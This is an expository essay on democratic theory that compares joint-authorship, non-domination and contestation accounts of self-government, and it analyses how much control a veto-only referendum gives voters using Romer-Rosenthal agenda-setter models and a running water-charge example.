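Lovett and Zuehl agree that equality matters but deny that it is the whole value of democracy. They imagine a society that replaces its legislature with an algorithm that always produces perfectly just laws. Its members are then politically equal because none of them has any political power, and no person rules over another. Lovett and Zuehl concede that a gravely unjust society would have strong reasons to do this, but they think its members would still lose something valuable, because they would no longer influence their own laws. A rigid and very detailed constitution has a similar effect, since its writers are dead and cannot dominate anyone. Kolodny accepts this implication and thinks such constitutions are bad only if they have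 bad results. Someone who feels no loss in the algorithm case will probably agree with him.

### Authorship that several people share

Even if the algorithm would take something away, Lovett and Zuehl still have to show that democracy can provide it. Their argument has roughly six steps.

1. People author a feature of their lives when it expresses their intentions, which means that those intentions helped to bring it about in the normal way.
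2. People can have joint intentions as well as individual ones.
3. When something expresses a joint intention, everyone who shares the intention is one of its authors, even if none of them controls it alone.
4. Joint authorship is valuable in much the same way as individual authorship.
5. In a democracy, citizens can form joint intentions about their laws, and their votes can bring those laws about.
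6. Citizens of a democracy can therefore jointly author their laws, and this is a form of autonomy.

Under step 3, a person can be an author of something without individually controlling it, contrary to what the sceptics assume. Lovett and Zuehl give the example of a jazz quartet. The drummer cannot decide alone how a piece will sound, but if the quartet plays it beautifully, the drummer is an author of its beauty.

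They adapt their account of joint intentions from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Suppose 600 residents of a town want to ban sprinklers during droughts. They have a joint intention if they meet three conditions. Each must aim for the group to bring about the ban together. Each must have a plan to contribute, perhaps by voting or collecting signatures, and these plans must be compatible. Most must also be ready to do their part if, and only if, they think enough others will do theirs for their own part to help. If the 600 wished for a ban but had no plan to do anything about it, they would have no joint intention. If the state then imposed a ban, they would get what they wanted without having authored it.

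This account also avoids a difficulty in Habermas's theory, which seemed to leave nobody to author the laws. Lovett and Zuehl do not need to posit a collective people with a mind of its own, because a joint intention consists of the connected attitudes of individual citizens. They add that if "The People" had a separate will, it would be mysterious how its autonomy could benefit any particular citizen.

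The sceptics could still object that one vote makes no difference to the result. Lovett and Zuehl answer that a vote can be a partial cause of a victory that would have happened without it, just as each atom in a thrown brick contributes to breaking a window. On their view, a citizen needs some influence of this kind, but her authorship does not shrink as the electorate grows, because it depends on how much the shared intention influenced the law. An intention that millions share can influence it a great deal.

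This may seem to make authorship too easy. If sharing a decision with millions of people does not weaken anyone's authorship of it, no one should mind the whole country voting on whom they marry. Lovett and Zuehl reply that people would often lose such votes, and that even those who won could easily have lost, so their authorship would be insecure. This is a good reason to keep marriage private, but a citizen who wins a vote on water rules could easily have lost it too. The reply to the sceptics therefore succeeds only in part, because citizens can author laws together, but less securely than they author their private lives.

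Authorship also depends on the available options. Someone who must choose between becoming an engineer and being shot does not author much of their career. Lovett and Zuehl think that people author a choice more fully when they have several options that they themselves find acceptable and importantly different. For a group, an option is real only if its members can coordinate on it. The forced labourers who built the pyramids did not author them, because they could not have decided together to go back to their farms. Anyone who started organising this would have been executed.

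### Outvoted citizens and elected representatives

If the town adopts the sprinkler ban by 600 votes to 400, Rousseau would tell the 400 that they were mistaken about the general will. Lovett and Zuehl concede that the losers did not author the ban, but they think the losers can still author much else. Most laws in force predate the latest vote, and today's losers may have helped to make them. People who disagree about a policy's details often agree about its general character. British citizens, for example, might disagree about whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service while sharing the intention that it should exist. Losers can also share the intention that their community decide such matters by voting, although they then author only the procedure and not its results.

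A well owner who wanted a drought rule but not its clause on private wells could therefore be an author of the rule's existence but not of the clause. Lovett and Zuehl accept that people who are always in the minority author much less, and that a deeply divided society can achieve less self-government than a united one.

These seem the right things to say about losing a vote, but they change what self-legislation is meant to achieve. Rousseau wanted a law's authors to be the same people who are subject to it. On the joint-authorship account, this happens only if everyone shares in the intention behind the law. Otherwise, some people must obey a law that others authored. Joint authorship can explain why it is good to take part in making laws, but not how the 400 remain free while they obey this one.

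Citizens can also author laws that their representatives write. Lovett and Zuehl's example is Social Security, the American pension system. They suppose that by 1932 many Democratic voters aimed to create it with their fellow Democrats, and planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt if enough others might join them. If their intention led to his election, to the large Democratic majorities of 1934 and to the law of 1935, they were joint authors of Social Security, although they wrote none of it. Citizens can guide representatives by electing people who share their views, or by punishing those who depart from those views.

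The example works only if the voters had this law in mind. Someone who voted for Roosevelt only because they wanted to end Prohibition would not be an author of Social Security, even if they later liked it. Parties offer many policies at once, so an election probably gives most of a law's supporters a weaker claim to authorship than the example suggests.

Citizens' intentions must also actually influence the laws. Lovett and Zuehl doubt that citizens could author the laws of a legislature chosen by lottery, because most people's intentions would have no effect on what it did. It would not help if the members passed exactly the laws everyone else would endorse with better information. By the same reasoning, the people do not author a law merely because it passes Kant's possible-consent test.

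Lovett and Zuehl also consider a small society whose elders make the important decisions but cannot force anyone to obey. If the community could easily remove the elders, its members are authors of the fact that the elders rule. They are not authors of the elders' decisions unless they also influence them. The power to dismiss a lawmaker therefore makes people authors of the arrangement under which laws are made, but not necessarily of the laws themselves.

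### Citizens who know little or are easily led

Joint intentions make people authors only if the intentions are really theirs. Lovett (2020), in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, worries that many citizens know too little about politics, reason about it badly and take their opinions from politicians. A graduate who chooses between banking and philosophy without knowing what either job involves does not choose very autonomously. The same is true of a graduate who chooses philosophy because a rival for the banking job manipulated her. Lovett thinks this applies to votes too, and that choices become gradually less autonomous as people know less and think less independently.

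The evidence is mostly American. Most Americans in 1954 could not name a single branch of their government. In an experiment by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, people who could choose which arguments about gun control to read mostly chose those on their own side, and they finished with more extreme views. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz studied the 2000 debate between George W. Bush and Al Gore over whether people should be able to invest their Social Security contributions in the stock market. About 70 per cent of the public had supported the idea, but almost all of Gore's strongest supporters who learned that he opposed it came to oppose it too. In another experiment, letters from state legislators changed the opinions of some constituents who disagreed with them, but adding more arguments did not make the letters more persuasive.

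Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because by Lovett's own standard the knowledge that matters is what helps people see which option fits their core values. Someone can know which candidate will protect their pension without being able to name a branch of government. More relevant evidence comes from the political scientist Larry Bartels, who used statistical simulation to estimate how Americans would have voted in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had been fully informed. The probability that a voter would choose a given candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about ten percentage points on average, and it would have differed by about twenty if everyone had voted at random. On this measure, actual voters were about halfway between informed and random voting. That leaves room for some joint authorship, though much less than the Social Security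 example suggests.

Lovett does not think experts can solve this problem. If a country lets its central bank set interest rates, the rates may be better, but they express the bank's will rather than the people's. However, citizens who have little democratic autonomy have less to lose by handing decisions to experts.

### Reiter's authorship principle

Reiter, who objects even to elected representation, would reject the Social Security example no matter how well informed the voters were. Reiter bases this objection on an authorship principle, which holds that laws get their legitimacy from being made by people who share in the consequences. An exclusion rule based on the same idea denies binding authority over a law to people it does not affect.

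The exclusion rule is attractive because members of parliament who all had private doctors could close public hospitals without suffering for it, much as households without wells could vote for a rule that burdened only well owners. Rousseau had tried to prevent this by requiring laws to apply to everyone. But the rule does not show that representation itself is wrong, because representatives usually have to obey the laws they pass and live with the consequences. During a sprinkler ban, for example, their own lawns turn brown too.

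Also, being affected by a decision probably does not always give someone a right to share in it. *Self Determination and the All Affected Principle* includes an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. So Reiter needs a further reason why the people affected by a law should make it together. That reason might be that the law can force them to obey, whereas the woman's answer forces none of her suitors to do anything. The example does not refute the exclusion rule, which only determines who must not decide.

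Reiter concludes that democracy must constrain or displace representation when authority moves away from the people who bear the consequences. This conclusion is also less drastic than the attack on representation may suggest, since it seems to leave room for representatives whom citizens keep under tight control.

### Blind deference

Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher in Habermas's tradition, tries to say what that control must involve. She accepts delegation but objects to what she calls blind deference. Her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* criticises proposals to improve decisions by having citizens accept whatever a better-informed group decides. Critics took "blind" in different ways, so *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont 2020) distinguishes three senses of the word.

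- Deference is politically blind when people have no reason to expect that the decisions will match those they would make themselves, if they thought about the matter with the relevant information.
- It is reflectively blind when people have no reason of any kind to defer to this person or body.
- It is informationally blind when people know nothing about the issue.

Lafont objects to politically blind deference. Residents who know nothing about groundwater can leave the details of a water rule to a representative who shares their priorities. Their deference is informationally blind, but they keep some control over the result. If they instead follow a panel of hydrologists because it is the best in the country, their deference is not reflectively blind, since they have a good reason to trust the panel's competence. It is still politically blind if, for all they know, the panel might sacrifice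 the town's farms to save its lawns.

Lafont argues that citizens must have equal, effective and ongoing opportunities to control the content of the decisions they have to obey. Free consent is not enough, since citizens who authorised a dictator to make every decision would not be living in a democracy even if they could later withdraw the authorisation. Her reasoning is close to Lovett and Zuehl's about the elders. Citizens keep control through elections and public argument, and by contesting decisions that have already been made.

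Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, applies this to experts. A central bank may set interest rates, but citizens must first decide on the goals, such as how to weigh unemployment against inflation. During the coronavirus pandemic, doctors and economists could explain the choices a country faced, but they had no right to decide which economic risks were worth taking to save lives. This qualifies Lovett's point about central banks, because citizens can still author the policy that an interest rate serves, even if the exact rate expresses the bank's will.

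The political theorist Robert Goodin replied that much deference is not blind, because people use their own judgement in deciding whom to follow. As Lafont recounts, he described two citizens who accept whatever the majority decides. The first is convinced by a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person what they want more often than any other rule. The second thinks majorities are the most likely to be correct. Goodin held that both govern themselves twice, since they help to choose the decision rule and then help to make the decisions.

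Lafont agrees about the first citizen, who expects majority rule to serve their own values. She thinks the second defers blindly, because a correct decision might go against everything that citizen cares about. Goodin suggested that some people might value correctness above all else. Lafont answers that nobody can make a decision their own just by believing it is probably correct. Suppose the majority approves gene editing of human embryos. Someone who merely accepts the verdict does not know whether to conclude that the procedure is harmless or that it is dangerous but worth the risk, so they cannot fit the decision with their other beliefs.

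This last argument seems to prove too much, because residents who leave the groundwater rules to a trusted representative may not know the reasons for them either, and Lafont allows that. Goodin's second citizen also has a fairly good answer if they believe they would reach the correct view with enough information and reflection. They would then have reason to expect the majority's decisions to match their own. But Lafont is right that choosing carefully whom to follow is different from controlling what they do, since a patient who chooses a surgeon carefully may still have no say once the operation begins.

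Easily led voters are a harder problem for Lafont. Someone who adopts whatever position their party takes can be confident that the party's decisions will match their opinions, because the party supplied those opinions. Lafont can reply that her test concerns what people would decide on reflection and with the relevant information. This reply helps as long as the party has not also shaped the values that would guide their reflection.

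### The same law made in three ways

Suppose a country adopts a law that bans sprinklers during droughts, fines offenders $50 and exempts vegetable plots. Sixty per cent of voters support it. The wording is the same in each of the following cases.

- Elected programme: a party promises this law in its election programme, wins 60 per cent of the vote and passes it in parliament.
- Commissioned draft: citizens vote for a law that will stop the wells from running dry, and decide that drinking water should come first, vegetable plots second and lawns last. They ask hydrologists and lawyers to write it, and 60 per cent approve the text.
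- Uninvited proposal: a board that nobody asked writes the law and puts it to a vote. Few people had thought about the wells before, but 60 per cent approve it.

The philosophers did not discuss this example, but their accounts imply roughly the following.

| Account | Elected programme | Commissioned draft | Uninvited proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolodny | The law is not up to any one voter; what matters is that nobody ranks above the others | The same | The same, but the board has a power over the agenda that nobody else has |
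| Lovett and Zuehl | Voters who backed the party for this law are its authors | Supporters author the priorities and the adoption of the law, but few of its details | Supporters author the adoption of the law, but little of its content |
| Reiter | Parliament makes the law, so citizens do not author it | Citizens can be authors if the experts have no binding authority | Citizens decide, but take little part in making the law |
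| Lafont | Not blind, if voters chose the party for its aims and can remove it | Not blind, because citizens set the priorities | Not blind for voters who judged the text themselves, but they do not control what comes next |
| Goodin | Not blind, if voters used their own judgement | Not blind, if they had good reason to trust the experts | Not blind, if they used their own judgement |

These accounts disagree most about the elected programme. Reiter considers it the clearest failure, although the voters knew what they were voting for. Lovett and Zuehl would ask how many people voted for the party because of its water policy. If most of those voters cared only about taxes, few people authored the law, even though 60 per cent voted for the party that passed it.

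The commissioned draft is the best case for counting someone who drafts nothing as an author, because the citizens' intention comes first and the experts carry it out. The experts still decide many things that the citizens' priorities leave open, such as the size of a fine, and citizens author those details only weakly if they can do no more than accept or reject the whole text.

Supporters of the board's uninvited proposal can jointly author its adoption, because Lovett and Zuehl's conditions do not require a joint intention to exist before the proposal does. During the campaign, supporters can come to aim at adopting the law together, plan to vote for it and count on enough others to do the same. Their votes then bring the law into force. If it had instead become law because nobody blocked it, most people would have had no such plan, and it would be much harder to find a joint intention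 that the law expressed.

The supporters' authorship is thin, though, because they could choose only between this text and the status quo. If the wells were about to run dry, the supporters might have approved almost any rule, which puts them in a position rather like the reluctant engineer's. Lovett's worry is also greatest here, since people who had never thought about the wells may depend on the board to explain the problem and why its law would solve it.

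A year later, most citizens might want to exempt small lawns as well. Those who elected a party on its programme could vote for another party or press the one they elected to change the law, and those who commissioned the draft could give the experts new instructions. If only the board can propose laws, the citizens who approved its law would have to wait for it to propose another.

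## Pettit's alternative: citizens as editors who can contest the law

According to the accounts of authorship considered so far, the problem with the board's uninvited water law is that citizens shaped so little of it. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would instead ask who can check the board, because he thinks people are free when they control every power they are subject to.

### Freedom as non-domination

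Pettit (2019), in *The General Will, the Common Good, and a Democracy of Standards*, takes this idea of freedom from the Roman republic, where the opposite of a free person was a slave. Pettit calls the master's power domination and, like Gregory, thinks it exists however kindly the master behaves. Freedom as non-domination is the absence of domination in a person's basic choices. Interference can remain possible, as long as it is difficult or risky enough that people don't live in fear of their neighbours or defer to them.

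Kramer and Carter doubt that this is a new idea of freedom. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* recounts their argument that the older idea of freedom as non-interference can explain the slave's condition just as well. Even if they are right, citizens have reason to care about what lawmakers could do to them, and Pettit's question about control still needs an answer.

Law protects people from domination by one another, but whoever makes the law may then dominate them all. Richard Price, an eighteenth-century mathematician and radical, held that even a benevolent government dominates its people if it has "discretion" over whether existing arrangements stand or change. For Pettit, whether a state dominates its people depends on who controls how it uses its power. He does not think its mere existence dominates them, because in a world of states the alternative to one's own state is somebody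 else's.

This makes the outvoted citizen's position easier to explain. Rousseau had to show that the 400 who opposed the sprinkler ban really willed it, whereas Pettit lets them go on thinking it a bad rule, provided they share control of the lawmakers equally with everyone else. In his seminar handout *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (2025), he proposes testing whether people who dislike a decision have reason to think it was just "tough luck" rather than the work of a hostile or indifferent will. The 400 could think so if the procedure had weighed their claims fairly, but the well owners could not if 950 other households had burdened them simply to keep their own lawns green.

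### Authors and editors

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, argues that a government can make two kinds of mistake. It can fail to adopt a policy that the community's shared reasons support, as when a town does nothing while its wells run dry. Pettit calls this a false negative. It can also adopt a policy that serves only a faction, such as closing one family's well to please their neighbours, which he calls a false positive.

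Elections and referendums mainly guard against false negatives, because candidates and parties compete to find policies that people will support. Pettit calls this authorial control, which the people exercise together. Contestation, or challenging what the government has decided or plans to do, guards against false positives. Pettit calls this editorial control, which people exercise individually or in groups. He compares these people to newspaper editors, who control their paper's articles in three ways.

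- Virtual control: editors share responsibility for an article they leave alone, because they could have stepped in.
- Inhibitory control: writers expect the editors' objections and censor themselves.
- Interventional control: editors reject an article, amend it or negotiate changes with the writer.

Editors also issue guidelines so that they need not correct the same fault every week. Pettit thinks constitutional limits serve the same purpose for citizens, by ruling out in advance what people would certainly challenge. An editor who negotiates over an article can end up looking like its co-author, and citizens whose complaint leads to a better proposal can look like co-authors of that proposal.

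An editor normally reads an article before printing it, but most residents of a town have never read its by-laws. Their silence about a by-law is a form of control only if they, or somebody they rely on, would have noticed if it were bad.

Pettit requires citizens to have both authorial and editorial control, so his theory does not endorse limiting them to the role of editors. Without authorial control, nobody would be under pressure to find the policies the community needs.

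Ratification is hard to classify under Pettit's distinction between authors and editors. He names the plebiscite as the primary means by which a people asserts its will, which makes it a form of authorship. But he describes as editorial the power of the popular assembly proposed by James Harrington, a seventeenth-century English republican, which would accept or reject measures proposed by a small senate. The difference seems to be who chooses the question put to the vote. If so, citizens in the veto-only role are editors even when they ratify every law.

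### Why citizens should not write every law by referendum

Pettit argues in the 2002 paper that having citizens vote on everything would destroy their editorial control. People can challenge a decision by argument only if it rests on reasons, and decisions made by a series of majority votes may not, even when every voter is consistent. Here is his example, applied to the water rule.

| Voter | Are the wells running dry? | If they are, should the town ban sprinklers? | Should the town ban sprinklers? |
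|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each voter's are consistent. A resident who wanted to contest the refusal to ban sprinklers would have no reasoning to challenge, because A and B refused on incompatible grounds. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can always avoid such inconsistency if it must work for every possible set of individual judgements and treat all voters and all questions equally.

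A smaller body can notice the contradiction and reconsider, so Pettit wants representatives to make most laws, with occasional referendums. He admits that representatives are often irrational too, but a governing party that wants to cut taxes and raise spending at least has to defend the combination at the next election. This is a good argument against government by constant referendum, but not against a single vote on a text with published reasons. It also raises a problem for a people that can only refuse laws. If experts wrote ten laws that depended on one another and voters rejected three, the other seven might make little sense.

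### What a challenge needs

Rousseau gave outvoted citizens no court in which to show that a majority had stopped aiming at the common good, and Kant denied that there could be a judge between ruler and people. Pettit developed his theory partly to supply what they left out. The conditions he set in 2002 and the institutions he describes amount to four requirements.

People who object need grounds, so there must be considerations that everyone accepts as relevant, even if they weigh them differently. The government must also publish its decisions and its reasons. If the town says it closed the Harpers' well to protect the shared supply, the Harpers can hire a hydrologist to show that their well does not draw on it.

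Citizens also need *channels* for contesting the law, such as courts, tribunals, ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against the government), newspapers and street protests. Pettit thinks campaigning organisations may matter more here than elected representatives do.

They need a *hearing*, in which someone has to consider the argument and answer it. Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014) describes a British case in which nothing obliged the government to respond to its critics' arguments. Campaigners persuaded the House of Lords to limit a bill they thought insensitive to the interests of many disabled people, but the government used its majority in the Commons to force the bill through.

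Finally, *someone other than the accused party must decide* the complaint. Geneva's Small Council failed this requirement when it judged complaints about its own conduct. People also have to trust the judge. Pettit cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and his colleagues, who found that people's satisfaction with a ruling depends on whether they think the process was impartial rather than whether they like the result.

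### Why a challenge is better than an individual veto

Pettit's account rules out a veto for each citizen, although a veto might seem to be the best protection against a dominating state. In the 2025 handout, he says that no one can control government on their own and that no one can reasonably think they are special, so each citizen can claim only an equal share of control.

A citizen with a veto could also dominate the rest. A right to challenge gives the owner of the town's largest lawn much less power over the neighbours, because the owner must argue from considerations that they also accept, and an impartial body can reject the challenge.

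Pettit (2024), in *Dispersing Power within the State*, sees a related danger in the United States, where a private lobby can sometimes defeat a policy by winning over a single legislator. The more people who can block a decision alone, the more targets there are for anyone with money. But if the Harpers can only challenge a decision, they may lose a case they deserved to win, whereas a veto would certainly have saved their well.

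### From two roles to many controls

Pettit has kept the idea of non-domination but has changed his account of how citizens control government. He distinguished elections from contestation at least as early as *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), and developed the distinction in papers over the next few years. In one of them, *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), he argued that elected politicians should hand some decisions to independent bodies, because politicians' interest in winning votes can distort their judgement.

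In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit puts less weight on the two roles and more on what they achieve together. Citizens need equal access to influence over government, and that influence must push government in a direction they can all accept. Much of this direction comes from standards that develop over time as people argue in public and learn which reasons their opponents will treat as relevant. In his 2019 chapter, Pettit calls this a democracy of common standards and contrasts it with Rousseau's democracy of common will.

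By 2024 Pettit was describing many separate controls. His keynote address, printed in *Opening Addresses* (2025), by Beazley, Pond and colleagues, takes Rome as the model. Only Roman officials could propose a law, and a popular assembly had to ratify it. Citizens also elected the officials, served in the courts, appealed to the tribunes and protested in front of the Senate. The handout for the talk, *Democracy* (2024), divides modern controls into disciplinary controls (such as the separation of powers), contestatory controls, and "selectional" controls, which determine who holds office. It advises readers to "avoid privileging election".

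Elections clearly matter less in Pettit's account than they did in 2002, when he held that they made the people an author. He now treats them as one way of choosing officials, valuable partly because rival candidates must accept free speech and free association. But he also now insists that the people control the constitution. Australians vote on amendments, but only when their government decides to hold a referendum. In the keynote he says he would prefer citizens to be able to start one themselves, under strict rules on campaign finance. Condorcet similarly wanted citizens to hold the initiative, through his censure.

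### Too little power, or power in the wrong hands

Critics object that an editor only reacts. The political theorist Nadia Urbinati, in *Unpolitical Democracy* (2010), criticises a trend among democracy's supporters to conceive of it negatively and to use deliberation as an antidote to democratic procedures. Pettit can reply that he has always required elections too, and that contestation sometimes produces new laws. In the 2002 paper he cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who found that Victorian governments improved conditions in factories and on emigrant ships after newspapers exposed abuses and the public was outraged. MacDonagh credited ministers' fear of seeming unresponsive, not the election of reformers. This is good evidence that protest can lead to new laws, but only where those who draft laws care what the public thinks of them.

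Contestation may also favour the status quo, since people can use each new opportunity to object to block a reform. In *Dispersing Power within the State*, Pettit responds by proposing to spread power moderately. In the United States, legislators can defy their party on any vote, and the two chambers and the president can all block one another. In Australia, the legislators who chose the prime minister must keep supporting the government or risk its fall, so most standoffs end in compromise. Pettit calls part of this explanation tentative. It suggests that contestation need not paralyse a government, but a resident whose well is running dry because no rule exists still has no decision to contest.

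Axtmann (2019), in *Freedom and Political Form*, makes the most sweeping criticism, arguing that Pettit's democracy leaves out the people as an actor that can transform its society. Pettit wants complaints heard "away from the tumult of popular discussion", and he trusts judges, central bankers and other appointed experts to decide roughly as citizens would if they had the same knowledge. Axtmann adds that affluent and educated people take part in politics much more than others, so the power to contest is far from equal. A political defeat that looks like tough luck may really be the result of someone else's wealth.

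Pettit argues that electing the experts, like electing judges, would give them motives that conflict with their jobs, and that citizens control them through tight briefs, open appointments and the right to challenge them. He also argues that constitutional limits come from the people as long as the people control the constitution. These arguments are a reasonable defence of an independent electoral commission, but they are much weaker where the constitution is nearly impossible to amend, as Pettit admits it is in the United States, because citizens there cannot easily change the terms on which judges check everyone else. To address inequality, he proposes limits on campaign money and perhaps compulsory voting, which would help at elections but would not help the Harpers pay for a hydrologist.

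### An editor who cannot commission

Pettit's comparison leaves out that real editors also commission articles. Suppose an editor could reject or amend whatever reporters submitted but could never ask for a story. She would have a good deal of control over each article and could keep out every false one, but she could not make the newspaper cover a subject that reporters ignored, even if the town's wells were running dry.

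If the editor also lost the power to amend, the reporters would write every alternative, and she could only accept their version or leave the space blank. The threat of rejection would still restrain the reporters, provided they needed her approval. Geneva's Small Council did not need approval.

In Pettit's terms, such an editor guards against false positives but can do nothing about false negatives. Price objected to rulers who had discretion over whether existing arrangements stood or changed. A people that can refuse every law has taken away its lawmakers' discretion to change things but not their discretion to keep things as they are, and to that extent the lawmakers still dominate it. Pettit's own remedy is to let citizens choose and remove the lawmakers as well. An editor who could dismiss her reporters would probably get her story about the wells, even if she could never ask for it.

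## How much control a power to refuse gives

A power to refuse leaves lawmakers free to keep things as they are. It may also leave them fairly free to change things, because people who dislike the status quo will accept much that they don't want in order to escape it. In the 1970s Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how much freedom lawmakers have to make such changes. They studied local budgets, which officials in many parts of the United States proposed and residents could only accept or reject. They cite a count of twenty-two states that required referendums on local school taxes and budgets.

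### A vote on one number

The following example simplifies the model in Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). Suppose a town's water department needs the residents' approval for the monthly water charge. Each resident has a favourite charge and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The median voter, whose favourite falls in the middle of the residents' favourites, wants $50. The department wants $90 because it would like better pipes and pumps than most residents care to pay for. The charge is now $20 and will stay there if the residents vote no. Only the department can make a proposal, and nobody can amend it.

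The median voter wants a charge of $50, which is $30 more than the present $20, so they will accept anything up to $80. Everyone who wants more than $50 also prefers $80 to $20, and together with the median voter they form a majority. If indifferent voters say yes, as Romer and Rosenthal assume, the department therefore proposes $80 and wins, which leaves the median voter no better off than before.

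The median voter's favourite policy is *m*, the status quo is *q* and the agenda-setter's favourite policy is *s*. Voters approve a proposal *x* only if it is no further from *m* than *q* is. When *q* < *m* < *s*, the policy adopted is the smaller of *s* and 2*m* − *q*.

| Status quo | Charges a majority would accept | Result if the department wants $90 | Result if the department wants $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
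| $0 | $0 to $100 | $90 | $50 |
| $20 | $20 to $80 | $80 | $50 |
| $40 | $40 to $60 | $60 | $50 |
| $60 | $40 to $60 | $60, because the department proposes nothing | $50 |

At a status quo of $0, the department gets everything it wants, as if there had been no vote. At $60, it makes no proposal because residents would reject anything higher, so the charge stays at $60 even though a majority would vote for $50 if given the chance. In every row, the charge ends up as far from the median voter's favourite as the status quo or the department's favourite, whichever is nearer. A veto is therefore more useful to people the closer the status quo is to what they want.

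If the department also wants $50, the result is $50 whatever the status quo is. Residents who wrote the charge and residents who could only refuse it would then get the same law, although they might not have the same reason to call it theirs. The veto has no effect here, since the department would have chosen $50 without a vote. If a new department wants $90, the veto lets residents keep the charge at $50 for as long as they want it there. But if the town grows and the median voter comes to want $70, the new department can raise the charge to $90.

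### When voters need a change

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to spend as much as it can on replacing a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will approve for the new one. If it is bad enough, they approve a sum that every one of them thinks too large. The decisive voter here is not always the one whose preferred sum is the median, because voters differ in how much they mind overspending. The formula 2*m* − *q* relies on the simplifying assumption that voters care only about how far a sum is from the one they prefer.

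It seems to follow that people can have too much power to refuse. Officials who need approval for every dollar can threaten voters, because a no vote would mean no service at all. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking. In the water example, a department that could charge $40 without asking would end up with $60, while one that had to ask for everything would get $90.

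Romer and Rosenthal applied this to a bill before Congress in 1976 that would require federal programmes to be reauthorised at least every five years. They thought the bill could strengthen the agencies wherever the public could not do without the programme, even though it looked like a way to control them. A law that expires unless people renew it has the same weakness, although renewal sounds like an extra ratification vote.

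A water department satisfied with $20 would be in the position of Geneva's magistrates. It would have no reason to propose anything, so residents who wanted $50 would have no proposal to refuse.

### Adding amendment or an initiative

If the residents could amend the proposal, someone would move to replace $80 with $50, and the motion would pass. Everyone who wants $50 or less would vote for $50 over any higher charge, and everyone who wants $50 or more would vote for it over any lower one. Both groups include the median voter, so each is a majority. The department would accept this, since it prefers $50 to $20. But when the status quo is $60, the power to amend changes nothing, because the department can foresee the amendment and keep the subject off the agenda.

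Whether an initiative would help there depends on how much trouble it is to use. Suppose residents find collecting signatures and campaigning for $50 as bad as a charge $10 away from their favourite. They will then launch an initiative whenever the charge is more than $10 off. If the status quo is $20, the department will anticipate this and propose $60 rather than $80, so the initiative changes the result even though nobody uses it. If the trouble is as bad as a charge $40 off, the department can safely propose $80.

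The cost also affects who can use the initiative. Romer and Rosenthal note that their model suits California's popular initiatives because launching a new proposal there is expensive. A wealthy group that wanted a charge of only $10 could wait until the charge was $80 and then put a $20 charge to a vote. The result would again be $30 away from the median voter's preferred charge, but this time the wealthy group would have set the agenda.

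### Several votes in a row

When the law is a single number and everyone knows what the voters want, holding more votes does not help the department, because no majority will raise the charge once it is $80. But most laws deal with several matters at once, and a series of votes on such laws can give the setter far more power.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four policies, which one could imagine as a town's packages of decisions on water, roads and schools. In each of three rounds, an agenda setter puts one package to a vote against the status quo, and the winner becomes the status quo for the next round. The first status quo is package D.

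| | Order of preference, best first |
|---|---|
| Setter | A, B, C, D |
| Voter 1 | D, A, B, C |
| Voter 2 | B, C, D, A |
| Voter 3 | C, D, A, B |

The setter proposes C, then B, then A. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to D, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so each proposal can win. The town ends up with A, although all three voters would rather have kept D.

Ali and colleagues prove that foresight does not protect voters from this. If they refused C in the first round, the setter could still move them from D to C and then to B in the two rounds left. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so they vote for C knowing that it leads to A. With enough rounds, the setter always gets her favourite policy if, for every other policy, she and a majority both prefer some alternative. This condition almost always holds in the standard model when policies can vary in three or more independent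 ways, and it usually fails when they can vary in only one or two. A setter therefore gains by bundling issues. She also gains from a deadline, since earlier work found that unlimited reconsideration severely constrains her.

### When the setter or the voters have to guess

The water department has so far known exactly what residents would accept. Suppose instead that the status quo is $20 and the department thinks the median voter is equally likely to want $40 or $50. If it asks for $60, the request will pass either way and leave it $30 short of the amount it prefers. If it asks for $80, the request is equally likely to pass, leaving it $10 short, or fail, leaving it $70 short. That is $40 short on average, so the department does better to ask for $60. Residents who want $50 then end up $10 away from it instead of $30, so they benefit from the department not knowing what they want.

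A setter who fears a refusal may offer a choice. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) finds conditions under which the setter does best to let the veto player pick anything between the status quo and the setter's favourite. One sufficient condition is that, within this range, the setter thinks the veto player's favourite is more likely to lie near the status quo than far from it. Residents could then choose $50. Under other conditions, the setter does best to offer only its own favourite.

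Repeated offers can help either side when the setter doesn't know what voters want. Voters may refuse a tolerable proposal in the hope of a better one, and Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, find that this can make the setter concede. But the paper also describes a way for the setter to avoid conceding. Suppose the status quo is 0, the setter wants 100, and the median voter wants either 40 or 70. The setter first offers just under 40. A median voter who wants 40 accepts. One who wants 70 refuses, which reveals that they would take 100 rather than stay at 0, so the setter then offers 100.

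Voters may also have to guess whether a complicated draft is good for them. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) consider a proposer who chooses among eight workable policies and knows what each would do. The person who must approve the choice can judge it only a quarter of the time. In about 84 per cent of cases, the proposer puts forward a policy that benefits both sides if one is available, and otherwise the one best for itself. Yet an approver who cannot judge the proposal accepts it only about 17 per cent of the time, and about two-thirds of all proposals fail.

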